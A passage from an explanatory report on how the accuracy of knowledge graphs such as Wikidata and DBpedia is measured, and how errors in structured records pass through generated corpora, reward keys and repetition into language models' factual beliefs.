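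Two-stage cluster sampling saves time by checking several facts about each entity. A program first picks entities with probability proportional to their number of triples. It then picks triples at random from each chosen entity, usually up to three or five. The graph's estimated accuracy is the average accuracy across the chosen entities.

This method does not favour entities with many triples or with few. Suppose entity *i* has Mᵢ triples, of which a share μᵢ is true. The expected value of the estimate is:

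Σ (Mᵢ/M) × μᵢ = (number of true triples) / M = μ

The drawback is that facts about the same entity tend to be wrong together. If an extractor confuses two people with the same name, it may attach a whole series of false triples to one of them. A second or third triple about an entity then provides less new information than a triple about another entity. The design effect measures how many more triples the audit needs as a result:

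design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of triples checked per entity, and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if an entity's triples are always all true or all false. With three triples per entity and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.2, so the audit needs about 235 triples instead of 196. But these triples cover only 79 entities, so the work takes 2.6 hours instead of 3.8. With a ρ of 1, the audit would need 588 triples and 6.5 hours. With these timings, cluster sampling saves time as long as ρ is below about 0.375.

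### Why the usual interval fails near 100%

The Wald interval becomes unreliable when nearly all the triples are correct, which is common in human-curated graphs. If every triple in the sample is correct, p(1 − p) is 0 and the interval has no width. Marchesin and Silvello describe an audit that stopped after all 30 sampled triples proved correct. It gave an accuracy of 100% with no margin of error, although the true figure was 90%. Another audit found 53 correct triples out of 55 and produced an interval from 92% to 101%.

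The chance of drawing 30 correct triples in a row is about 4% in a graph that is 90% accurate (0.9³⁰) and 74% in one that is 99% accurate. If the minimum sample was 30, most audits of the 99% accurate graph would therefore stop at 30 triples and report 100% accuracy.

Marchesin and Silvello recommend the Wilson interval, which moves the centre of the estimate away from 0% and 100% and never shrinks to nothing. With *z* = 1.96, it is:

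(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

When all 30 triples are correct, this gives an interval from 88.7% to 100%, which contains the true value of 90%. The margin of 5.7 points is above the limit of 5, so the audit continues.

For both intervals, 95% means that the method captures the true accuracy in 95% of repeated audits. It is easy to misread as the chance that this particular interval contains the true accuracy. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, argue for Bayesian credible intervals, which do permit that reading. The auditors start with a probability distribution for the accuracy and update it with the results. If they start by treating every accuracy as equally likely, 30 correct triples out of 30 give a 95% credible interval from 90.8% to 100%. That narrowly misses the true 90% in the example, as a 95% interval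 sometimes will after an unlucky sample. The main practical gain is that the new method reduced annotation by up to 47% when the audit required high precision.

No interval of either kind allows for annotators who make mistakes, or for a sample that leaves out part of the graph.

### The measured accuracies

Several of the accuracy figures that researchers now use come from a few small annotated samples. Ojha and Talukdar published two of these samples in 2017, one of sports facts from NELL and one of general facts from YAGO2. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) lists a larger sample from DBpedia, which apparently comes from *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024).

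No comparable figure seems to exist for Wikidata as a whole. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of how much factual knowledge language models hold, includes web checks of obscure Wikidata facts. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) checks whether Wikidata's references support its statements, not whether the statements are true.

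| Graph and year of study | Sample | Who checked it | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, 2010 | 300 facts of all kinds | Human judges | The judges considered the fact true | 74% |
| NELL, 2017 | 1,860 facts about sport | Crowd workers | A yes-or-no verdict on the fact | 91% |
| YAGO2, 2017 | 1,386 general facts | Human annotators | A yes-or-no verdict on the fact | 99% |
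| DBpedia, 2024 | 9,344 facts on varied topics | Lay workers, with quality control by experts | A yes-or-no verdict on the fact | 85% |
| Wikidata, 2026 | About 120 checks, mostly of obscure facts | The study's own web checks | The web confirmed the fact | 25% to 100%, depending on the predicate |
| Wikidata, 2021 | 2,310 references | Scripts and crowd workers | The cited source stated the fact | 92% |

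Overviews of the field also quote accuracies of over 95% for YAGO2 and 99% for Freebase. These figures are hard to use without knowing which facts were sampled and what counted as correct.

The graphs can't be reliably ranked from this table because the samples cover different kinds of facts. NELL's 2010 run was far more reliable on athletes' teams than on card games, so a sample about sport probably overstates NELL's overall accuracy. The 91% for NELL therefore does not show that it was more accurate than DBpedia. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the triples had been independent, the margins would be only about 1.3 points for the NELL sports sample, 0.7 for DBpedia and 0.5 for YAGO2.

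An audit describes only the version of a graph that the researchers sampled, and DBpedia and Wikidata have both changed since they were audited. Even at 99% accuracy, a graph with 262 million triples would contain about 2.6 million false ones.

Some datasets have low accuracy because researchers added errors to them. FactBench, a test set for fact-checking programs, is 28% accurate because its makers generated most of its false triples. Marchesin and colleagues (2026) made three versions of YAGO 4.5 by replacing entities with others of the same type until 75%, 50% or 25% of the triples were correct. The researchers chose these percentages, so they don't show the error rate of the real YAGO, although the size of each version (20.4 million triples) can make them look like large-scale measurements.

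### False, outdated, imprecise and missing facts

Marking each fact as right or wrong groups facts that were never true with facts that are out of date. Wikidata attributed Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to Susse Frères, which was only the foundry that cast it in bronze. Wikidata also placed the headquarters of the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, which was correct until the company moved to San Jose in 2019. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* lists both as errors, but the sculpture's creator needs to be replaced, while the old headquarters could stay in the graph with an end date.

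Imprecise values are harder to judge. Wikipedia gave the course length of the 1949 Ulster Grand Prix as 26.5 km, and DBpedia had 27 km. Two reviewers who checked DBpedia by hand disagreed about whether such rounding was an error. Whether the triple counts as false depends on how much rounding the rule allows.

The rule for what counts as wrong can affect measured accuracy more than the sampling method does. Suppose a sample of 1,000 triples contains 40 that were never true, 50 that are outdated and 60 that are imprecise. The accuracy is 96% if only the first group counts as wrong, 91% if outdated triples also count, and 85% if all three groups do.

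Some statements are disputed. For example, Wikidata assigns Cape Plaka in Crimea and Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands to particular countries, but governments disagree about who owns them. An annotator has to take a side or discard the statement.

Missing facts do not affect accuracy, because the formula counts only triples that are in the graph. Maintainers can raise a graph's accuracy by deleting every triple they doubt, even if many of those triples are true. Software can't always distinguish a missing fact from a false one. If Wikidata lists B as the spouse of A but not A as the spouse of B, either the second triple is missing or the first is wrong. Shenoy and colleagues point out that a program can't determine which from the two records alone.

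### Differences between predicates

An overall accuracy can conceal large differences between kinds of fact. The web checks in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gave these results for obscure entries in Wikidata:

| Fact | Share confirmed | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | About 95% | Occasional wrong year |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation in place of a person |
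| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% | The foundry in place of the sculptor |
| Screenwriter | 50% | Credit for the story treated as credit for the screenplay |
| Headquarters | 25% | Former locations |

The pattern is plausible, since companies move more often than rivers change course. "Screenwriter" and "creator" also depend on distinctions that an editor or an import program can easily miss. But the exact percentages are not very reliable, because the study made only about 120 checks across ten kinds of fact. If it made 12 checks of headquarters and three passed, the Wilson interval for their accuracy would run from 9% to 53%.

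The accuracy of extractors also varies by type of fact, on a larger scale. *CERES* (2018) describes a program that extracts facts from websites whose pages follow a regular layout. The paper reports that the program's precision on film sites was 98% for cast members, 94% for directors, 41% for release dates and 25% for composers. The program extracted 132,891 release dates, so about 78,000 of them were wrong.

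Precision also varied with the direction of a relation. It was 93% when the program recorded who had written a film and 52% when it recorded which films a person had written. The two predicates express the same relation, but the program extracted them from different kinds of page.

A graph's average accuracy can therefore be far from the accuracy of any type of fact in it. A graph that contained only the cast members and release dates from *CERES* would have an accuracy of 85%, the same as the DBpedia sample, but users would almost always get correct answers about cast members and usually get wrong release dates.

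### Popular and obscure facts

Because most users never see most of a large graph, Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso designed their DBpedia audit to prioritise facts that are more useful to applications such as search. Their framework combines sampling with active learning, which uses earlier results to choose what annotators should check next. They collected judgements from experts and lay workers, and found that language models acting as judges tend to overestimate a graph's accuracy.

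An audit of this kind can estimate a weighted accuracy, in which each triple counts in proportion to a weight *w*, such as how often people look it up:

weighted accuracy = Σ w(t) × 1(t) / Σ w(t)

Accuracy weighted by how often facts are looked up can differ greatly from the share of triples that are true. Suppose the most popular tenth of a graph is 98% accurate and receives 90% of lookups, while the rest is 84% accurate. The graph is about 85% accurate overall, but users get a correct fact about 97% of the time.

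Popular entities may have fewer errors. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which checks the types of entities in triples, samples popular and random entities separately because popular ones draw on better Wikipedia articles and more human checking. Some obscure Wikidata facts scored low, which is consistent with this, but the study that scored them had no matching sample of famous entities.

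Weighted accuracy suits a search engine that answers common questions. When a developer turns an entire graph into training text, as Common Corpus did with Wikidata, the text includes every obscure triple alongside the popular ones. Plain accuracy is then the better guide, at least before any filtering.

### What Wikidata's edits and rules reveal

Shenoy and colleagues looked for signs of error in Wikidata without checking whether its statements were true. They compared 311 weekly copies of the database, starting in October 2014, and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not restored. They also counted 10 million deprecated statements, such as the statement that Pluto is a planet, which editors had marked as superseded or wrong but left in the database.

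The number of removals differs from the number of errors, partly because many removals were housekeeping. Nearly 28% involved an entity that editors had merged with a duplicate. For 61.5% of the dates that disappeared, the replacement was the same date in another format. Other edits changed "Pamela C Rasmussen" to "Pamela C. Rasmussen". The count also leaves out false statements that no editor has noticed.

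Deprecated statements are an equally poor guide to the overall error rate. About 90% of them use five predicates, four of which are astronomical measurements such as the distance of a star from Earth. Astronomy editors apparently keep old values and mark them as deprecated, while editors in other fields delete them.

The researchers then tested whether statements obeyed the rules that Wikidata's community has set for its predicates. Some rules are mandatory, some are normal and others are only suggestions. The table shows the share of statements that broke four kinds of rule:

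| Rule | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject has a permitted type | 0.08% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
| A required companion statement is present | 0.02% | 0.82% | 8.01% |
| The inverse statement is present | 1.99% | 2.79% | 4.55% |
| A symmetric relation appears in both directions | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

A knowledge graph can have a low rate of violations and still have many errors. A false birthplace, such as Vienna for Mozart, passes a type check as long as it is a place. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) points out that a common test for typing errors, which looks for entities with two incompatible types, gives only a lower bound because compatible types can also be wrong.

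Correct facts can also cause violations. Wikidata's predicate "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke the rule about its subject. In 28 of them, the subject was a vein, such as the external jugular, and the statement gave the direction of blood flow. Shenoy and colleagues suggest changing the rule instead of the statements.

Type checks depend on Wikidata's class hierarchy, which also contains errors. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) reports wrong classifications, overly general links and redundant links in the areas it examined. An error high in the hierarchy can affect the checks on everything below it.

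Still, a rule violation is a useful sign that a statement may be wrong. Among statements subject to a mandatory type rule, 33% of those removed from Wikidata had broken it, compared with 0.08% of those still there. The gap is so large partly because editors use lists of violations to decide what to fix. The figures show that many violations lead to a removal, but they don't measure how many errors break no rule.

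### Whether the references support the statements

Wikidata's guidelines ask for references on most statements, so that readers can check them. Amaral and colleagues examined a random fifth of the database, about 196 million statements, and found that 77% had at least one reference. Some of the others, such as the statement that the Sun is a star, did not need one.

They then checked 2,310 references, 385 in each of six languages. By the Wald formula, a sample of 385 gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points in the worst case, when the true share is 50%. Where a reference led to a database that software could query, a script compared the values. For most of the rest, five crowd workers read the page and voted on whether it contained the statement's subject, predicate and object.

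On average, 91.7% of the references supported their statements, ranging from 87% for Dutch sources to 95% for Swedish ones. This average weights each language equally, although English sources are far more common in Wikidata, so it only approximates the figure for the whole database.

Links to a specific Wikipedia page supported the statement they were cited for 98% of the time, and links to other websites did so 90% of the time. References that only named a source, such as a book or a database, did so 26% of the time. These references were a small minority, and a failure did not necessarily mean that the source contradicted the statement, because the checkers often had no direct way to find the relevant passage.

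A statement can also be false even when its reference supports it. The researchers classed only 67% of the references as authoritative, mainly because many pointed to Wikipedia or its sister projects, which anyone can edit. Links to Wikipedia scored best for support, but they can still pass on Wikipedia's errors.

A statement without a reference can still be true. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) found 53 statements about the Czech president Václav Havel that lacked a reference required by Wikidata's rules. One was that he had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize, and a web search quickly found two pages that confirmed it.

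Many statements share a reference, so one bad source can cause many errors. Amaral and colleagues found a single reference, to an import from the Cebuano-language Wikipedia, on more than 700,000 statements. A systematic mistake in that import would affect many entities. Cluster sampling by entity would not reveal that the errors share a source, but an auditor could discover this by grouping them by reference.

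## How structured records become training text

A developer who wants a language model to learn from a knowledge graph can turn the triples into sentences and add them to the training text. A false triple normally becomes a false sentence, and the conversion can also introduce errors into true ones, for example by dropping a date or adding a detail missing from the graph.

### Turning Wikidata into sentences

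In *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020), Agarwal, Ge and colleagues converted the English part of Wikidata, about 45 million triples, into a corpus of some 18 million sentences called KELM. As far as they knew, nobody had turned a full knowledge graph into text before.

The sentence-writing model needed training examples that paired triples with sentences expressing them. A program made these pairs from Wikipedia by searching the opening section of each entity's article for the objects of that entity's triples. If a sentence contained any known name of an object, the program paired the sentence with the triple. It did not check the predicate, because a relation can be worded in too many ways. The program found sentences for 16 million triples, or 35% of the total.

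The researchers expected few mistakes, since a sentence near the top of an article usually does explain how its subject relates to the things it names. But all four of the pairs that the paper prints as examples are loose in some way:

| Triple or triples | What the paired sentence states | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| *Das Tagebuch der Anne Frank*, country, Germany | Universal released the film in Germany in March 2016 | A film can open in a country without coming from it |
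| Obama's 2012 campaign, end time, 6 November 2012 | The campaign's formal announcement was on 4 April 2011 | The end date is missing, and the "2012" in the campaign's name probably caused the match |
| Neff Maiava, dates of birth and death, occupation | Maiava was an American Samoan professional wrestler | "American Samoan" is not in the triples |
| Blue whale, parent taxon, *Balaenoptera* | The blue whale (*Balaenoptera musculus*) belongs to the suborder Mysticeti | The parent taxon appears only as part of the species name |

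A model trained on such pairs learns to omit facts from its input and to add facts the input doesn't contain. *WDV* (Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl, 2022) describes both faults as general weaknesses of datasets that match triples to text in this way.

Agarwal and colleagues saw the second fault in their own model. When they gave it Maiava's dates without an occupation, it wrote that the wrestler "was an Albanian actor". Wikipedia biographies tend to open with dates and an occupation, so the model supplied an occupation. The claim is a hallucination, but if it entered a training corpus, a later model that repeated it would be making an inherited error.

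The researchers tried to make the generated sentences match their triples in two ways. They first trained T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, on the matched pairs, and then briefly on WebNLG, a small collection in which each sentence contains exactly what its triples state. Another model then scored how well each generated sentence matched its triples, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 1%. The scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.73), but discarding a fixed 1% removes only about 180,000 sentences, however many are faulty. If 5% of the sentences misstated their triples, at least four fifths of the faulty ones would remain.

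Annotators rated sentences from 200 groups of triples and gave them an average of 4.36 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. A version trained only on the loosely matched pairs scored 2.73, though only one annotator rated it. The clean examples evidently helped a great deal. The paper doesn't report how many of KELM's sentences are false, and we can't work that out from an average rating.

To test whether KELM was useful, the team added it to the text collection of REALM, a model that fetches passages both while it trains and when it answers:

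| Test | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and raw triples | Wikipedia and KELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Google users | 38.8% | 40.3% | 41.5% |
| WebQuestions | 40.8% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| Births and deaths of people | 67.4% | 76.3% | 80.3% |

Sentences worked better than raw triples, and the largest gain was on the kind of fact that Wikidata records most systematically. KELM was a poor substitute for Wikipedia, though, and accuracy on the Google users' questions fell to 22.6% with KELM alone. REALM could look up the sentences, so these results do not show how well an ordinary model would remember them after training.

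### How a true record loses its date

Many facts are true only for a certain period. Wikidata handles this with qualifiers, which are details attached to a statement, such as a start date. About 36% of its 1.7 billion statements have at least one qualifier, according to *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026).

One of KELM's examples is a footballer called Edu, born in 1949, who played for the Mexican club Tigres UANL from 1978 to 1983. In Wikidata this is a single statement with two qualifiers. A triple has no room for qualifiers, so the KELM program split the statement into three:

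- (Edu, member of sports team, Tigres UANL)
- (Edu, Tigres UANL start time, 1 January 1978)
- (Edu, Tigres UANL end time, 1 January 1983)

The membership triple now has no date. The researchers gave these triples one at a time to a comparison model, a version of T5 trained only on WebNLG. The model wrote from the membership triple that Edu "is a member of Tigres UANL", which was false because Edu had left the club 37 years before the paper appeared. It wrote a garbled sentence from the last triple, in which the "end time" seems to belong to the club, as if Tigres UANL had closed in 1983.

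KELM's own model correctly wrote that Edu had played for the club between 1978 and 1983 because it received all three triples together. The program builds groups of up to five triples about the same entity. It starts with a random triple, then repeatedly adds the one whose predicate most often shared a sentence with the previous predicate in the matched pairs. The published procedure has no rule that keeps a membership together with its dates. For a player with many clubs, the dates could easily end up in a different group, and Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

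The quality filter would probably miss such a mistake, because it compares each sentence only with the triples in its group, and "Edu is a member of Tigres UANL" matches the membership triple. WDV has a similar gap. It replaces loose matching with one sentence for each of 7,600 Wikidata statements, but its model receives only the names of the subject, predicate and object, so it cannot include a date from a qualifier.

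Simple scripts only put names into fixed slots, so they don't invent details. The Common Corpus line about Franz Liszt's citizenship has no verb, so its tense can't be wrong, but it also has no dates. When a language model paraphrases such lines, as Phi-4 did for the Dutch GPT-NL corpus, it can add details that weren't in them.

### Matching facts to text that people wrote

FactNet finds Wikipedia passages that already state the facts, instead of generating new sentences. Shen and colleagues linked Wikidata statements to 3.01 billion places in 316 language editions of Wikipedia, using copies of both projects from November 2025. Each statement keeps its qualifiers and references, and each link gives the exact position of the evidence. Developers can use these links to train retrieval systems. In the team's own test, a system trained on FactNet answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a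 general-knowledge quiz, compared with 67.8% for one that used plain Wikipedia text.

FactNet's program has the same basic weakness as KELM's. It mostly checks whether a known value appears on the subject's page, without working out whether the text expresses the right relation. The team therefore had people check 4,200 matches, and estimated that 92.1% of all matches were correct, with a 95% interval from 91.3% to 92.9%. Accuracy depended on the type of match:

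| What the program found | Share of all matches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the right entity | 35% | 97.3% |
| A value in an infobox | 20% | 94.4% |
| A matching date, number or other text | 35% | 88.9% |
| A weak match in the article's introduction | 10% | 80.8% |

At that rate, about 240 million of the links point to text that does not support the statement. The program also missed an estimated 24% of the facts it should have found, and it did worst on dates and on relationships such as marriage. A developer who trains only on the matched facts will therefore have too few dates and relationships.

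A wrong link gives a statement false provenance, though the statement may still be true. A correct link shows only that Wikipedia and Wikidata agree, possibly because one copied the other. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some infoboxes take their values from Wikidata. If an editor or a bot copied a false date from Wikidata into an article's infobox, the infobox would count as evidence for that date in FactNet.

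Their main answer is that people wrote most of the evidence sentences, and that users who need independent evidence can leave out the infoboxes, which is a sensible precaution. Their argument that the 94.4% figure for infoboxes helps validate the method is less convincing, because copied values would match whether or not they were true.

### Pages that are filled from databases

Structured data can also enter training text indirectly, when it is copied from databases into web pages. An editor or a bot can paste a Wikidata value into a Wikipedia article, or a template can fetch the value each time the page loads. A fetched value appears on the displayed page but not in the article's source code, so whether it reaches a model can depend on which version a developer collects. Film sites, online shops and sports sites also generate pages from databases. Once a crawler has saved such a page as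 text, it may be impossible to tell which sentences a person wrote and which came from a record.

The evidence for this route is incomplete. It is well documented that Wikipedia infoboxes use Wikidata, and training collections usually include Wikipedia. But Shen and colleagues do not estimate how many infobox values come from Wikidata, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much training text began as structured data. The amount could be large, since one Wikidata value can appear in many language editions of Wikipedia. Such repetition also affects what a model learns.

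### An extracted graph that decides the reward

When a graph supplies the answer keys for reinforcement learning, an extraction error can change which answers earn a reward. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, made such keys for agriculture, law and medicine. The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct built a graph from specialist texts. A program then picked chains of three entities joined by two relations and hid one entity in each chain. The language model turned each chain into a fill-in-the-blank question, with the hidden entity's name as the answer key.

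In one example, the question describes a nerve disease called CMT2C and asks for the gene that causes it. The key is TRPV4. The model in training earns a reward with three parts:

R_total = R_format + R_answer + R_reason

R_format is worth up to 0.75 for a properly laid-out response. R_answer is 6 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. R_reason is the share of checklist items that the model's reasoning satisfies, but it counts only if the answer matches. A response can therefore earn up to 7.75 if its answer matches and at most 0.75 otherwise.

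If the extractor had recorded the wrong gene, a model that correctly answered TRPV4 would score at most 0.75, while one that gave the recorded gene could score the full 7.75. The checklist would not correct this, because a language model writes it from the question and the answer key. In the real example, one checklist item requires the reasoning to identify the gene as TRPV4, and with a false key it would presumably require the wrong gene instead.

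The training method limits the damage from some false keys. It compares eight attempts at each question and reinforces the better ones, so it can reward a false key's answer only if at least one attempt gives that answer. A false key is therefore more harmful when the model already gives its answer some of the time, as it might with a common misconception.

Two doctoral students compared 200 entities and 200 relations from the graph with the source texts and found that 97.0% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations were consistent with the text. An automatic check gave much lower figures, 72.6% for entities and 81.0% for relations, even though the judge was the same model that had built the graph. The two checks used different criteria, so the true rate of extraction errors is uncertain. If errors are independent, about 9% of the two-relation chains would contain an unsupported relation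 at the students' rate, and about 34% at the automatic judge's rate. Not all of these chains would have a false key, since the error could be elsewhere in the chain.

The students checked whether the graph agreed with its source texts, so an error in a source would have passed. Their results therefore don't ensure the graph's factual accuracy, although Yuan and colleagues write that they do.

The training still worked well overall. After it, a small Qwen model averaged 72.2% on medical tests, compared with 68.0% for the standard version of the same size. When a much smaller model built the graph and wrote the questions, the score on one medical exam fell only from 78.5% to 76.7%. This suggests that the method tolerates some extraction errors, but the team did not measure how many more errors the smaller model made or test whether the trained models had learned particular false facts.

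### When models write the sources

A language model can also supply the facts in a knowledge graph from memory. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski built such a graph, GPTKB 2.0, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and describe it in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026). They first asked the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. A program then asked about the entities named in the answers, and repeated this with each new set of answers. After 70 days and about $7,000 in fees, the graph had 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

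A human check of 200 triples against web sources found 94.5% true and 2.0% false. The web neither clearly supported nor contradicted the other 3.5%. The 2.0% is only four triples, so the Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, or between 300,000 and 1.9 million false triples in the whole graph. The share of true triples is higher than the 85% measured for DBpedia, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-5.1 determined which facts were included.

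Some of the errors came from matching names to entities. When the program decided that two different names meant the same entity, it was wrong in 9 of 100 checked cases. The eurozone has 21 members, but GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and a simpler version that identified entities by name alone listed 365.

To keep such entities apart, GPTKB 2.0 gives each one a short description. In a companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), an automatic judge marked 92.8% of triples as true and 0.5% as false when given the subject's description, but 80.0% as true and 7.7% as false without it. Turning these triples into training sentences without the descriptions could therefore produce many false or misleading sentences, much as with Edu's missing dates.

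Unlike NELL, GPTKB 2.0 does not train its model, GPT-5.1, on the triples the model produces, so errors in the graph do not change the model. An error can still spread within the graph, because when a false triple names something that does not exist, the program may prompt GPT-5.1 for facts about it, and GPT-5.1 may generate some. Human checkers could not verify 2.0% of the entities, or 4.6% of those missing from Wikidata. Entities missing from Wikidata make up over a third of the graph and are the hardest for an outsider to check.

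The website lets users see how the program reached an entity and why it merged two names, but the triples have no references to outside evidence. Hu and colleagues present the graph as an approximation of what GPT-5.1 believes and warn against treating it as a gold standard. But anyone can download the graph, and a developer who used it as training text would pass one model's mistakes to another. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

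Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, publishes text written by a model. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that 56% of the Grokipedia articles in its sample derive from English Wikipedia and are on average 90% similar to the originals. Grokipedia cites more sources than Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them are reliable.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined two Grokipedia articles. One merged him with a baseball player of the same name and credited the combined person with 19 years in the minor leagues. This is an entity-linking error in prose. The other article was about the right person but contained 32 errors, only seven of which Adair classed as hallucinations. He found no errors in the corresponding Wikipedia article, so the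 mistakes probably came from material that Grok, xAI's model, had added. Two articles are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole site.

Mistakes in Grokipedia could also go uncorrected for months. In August 2026, DiResta and Robertson reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that they could find no article that had changed since 24 April. They counted 13,002 suggested edits awaiting a decision. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September.

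Other AI systems use Grokipedia as a source. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted about 356,000 citations of it in AI answers, most from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. The count comes from Ahrefs, a marketing-data company that collects its own set of prompts and answers, so it does not show what share of all AI answers cite Grokipedia. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests in which the Guardian found such citations in answers about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and about the historian Richard Evans.

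A citation shows that a system retrieved a page, but not that the cited claim was false or that any model trained on the page. Still, a false value in Wikidata could enter a Wikipedia infobox, pass into a Grokipedia article and reappear in a chatbot's answer. Someone who checked that answer would find the same value in both encyclopedias, even though both got it from one Wikidata record.

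## How a repeated error becomes a model's belief

A false value that spreads from one database to encyclopedias and other websites can appear many times in a model's training text. Whether the model then gives that value as its answer depends largely on how often the false and true values each appear. It also depends on how the statements are worded, what kind of text they appear in, how plausible the error is and how large the model is.

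### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on quiz questions with the number of relevant documents in their training text. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, an entity-linking program counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

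These counts are rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so about three of every ten counted documents may state the fact.

The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the model had already answered wrongly.

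Adding more web text might not help with rare facts, because a fact with few true mentions in one large training collection will probably have few in another. The rank correlations between the document counts in five collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, trained models on 46 million Wikidata triples to produce each triple's object from its subject and predicate. On a sample of these triples, the largest model, LLaMA-2-13b, scored 81.6% for word overlap between its answers and the stored objects. The smaller T5-large scored 63.1%. All the models learned popular entities better than rare ones.

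The study did not test false triples separately, but two features of its training procedure would affect them. Where Wikidata gave several objects for the same subject and predicate, the program kept one at random, so a false value was as likely to be kept as a true one. The program also trained the model more often on the triples the model predicted worst. These would tend to include false triples that contradicted the model's earlier training, so the program would repeat them more often than true triples the model already predicted well.

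### What each exposure adds

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learned individual facts. They resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form and some in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the key words of each fact.

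The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly in line with the logarithm of time:

change in retained share ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two points in time, measured in training steps since the probability peaked, and *a* is the rate of forgetting. The gain therefore shrinks by about the same amount between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the model from the middle of pretraining, *a* was 0.25 for identical passages and 0.21 for reworded ones when the test repeated a sentence from the passage. Identical copies produced a larger gain at first, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two gains were about equal. The difference in forgetting was less consistent late in pretraining, when the model forgot the reworded passages slightly faster on tests that combined several sentences.

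If a fact appears so rarely that a model forgets what it learned from one exposure before the next, the model may never retain it. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models do badly on obscure facts. The same forgetting should also protect models from most isolated errors, since a false triple that appears once among trillions of tokens will probably have little effect. This protection weakens when software repeats the triple, as when one Wikidata value appears in many language editions of Wikipedia.

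The OLMo model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. Larger models should therefore need fewer repetitions to learn a claim, whether or not it is true.

In experiments with invented biographies, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models needed some variation in wording, and especially in the order of the facts, to make flexible use of what they had memorized. Paraphrasing triples before training, as the makers of the Dutch GPT-NL corpus did, should therefore make the facts easier to learn, whether they are true or false.

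### A famous fact and an obscure one

The same kind of error can be harmless for one fact and decisive for another. Suppose the training text gives a famous composer's true birthplace 40 times and a false one 10 times. For an obscure composer, it gives the true birthplace once and a false one five times. For each composer, every false mention was copied from a single false database record.

The simplest assumption is that a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the mentions. With T true and F false mentions:

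p(false) = F / (T + F)

| | Famous composer | Obscure composer |
|---|---|---|
| True mentions | 40 | 1 |
| False mentions, all copied from one record | 10 | 5 |
| Probability of the false answer | 20% | 83% |
| Most probable answer | True | False |
| Probability of the false answer if the record counted only once | 2.4% | 50% |

Without the false record, the false answer would have zero probability for both composers. The record raises it to 20% for the famous composer, but the true answer remains the most probable. For the obscure composer, the record makes the false answer the most probable. Two copies would outnumber the obscure composer's single true mention, while it would take 41 to outnumber the famous composer's true mentions.

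The calculation assumes that every mention counts equally, that there is only one false value, and that the model has no other clues, such as the composer's nationality. The first assumption probably gives copies too much weight, because developers remove many duplicates from training text and models forget identical passages faster. But if each copy counted half as much as an independent mention, the false answer would still have a probability of 71% for the obscure composer, compared with 11% for the famous one. For the obscure composer, the true and false answers would be equally likely only if each copy counted a fifth as much as an independent mention.

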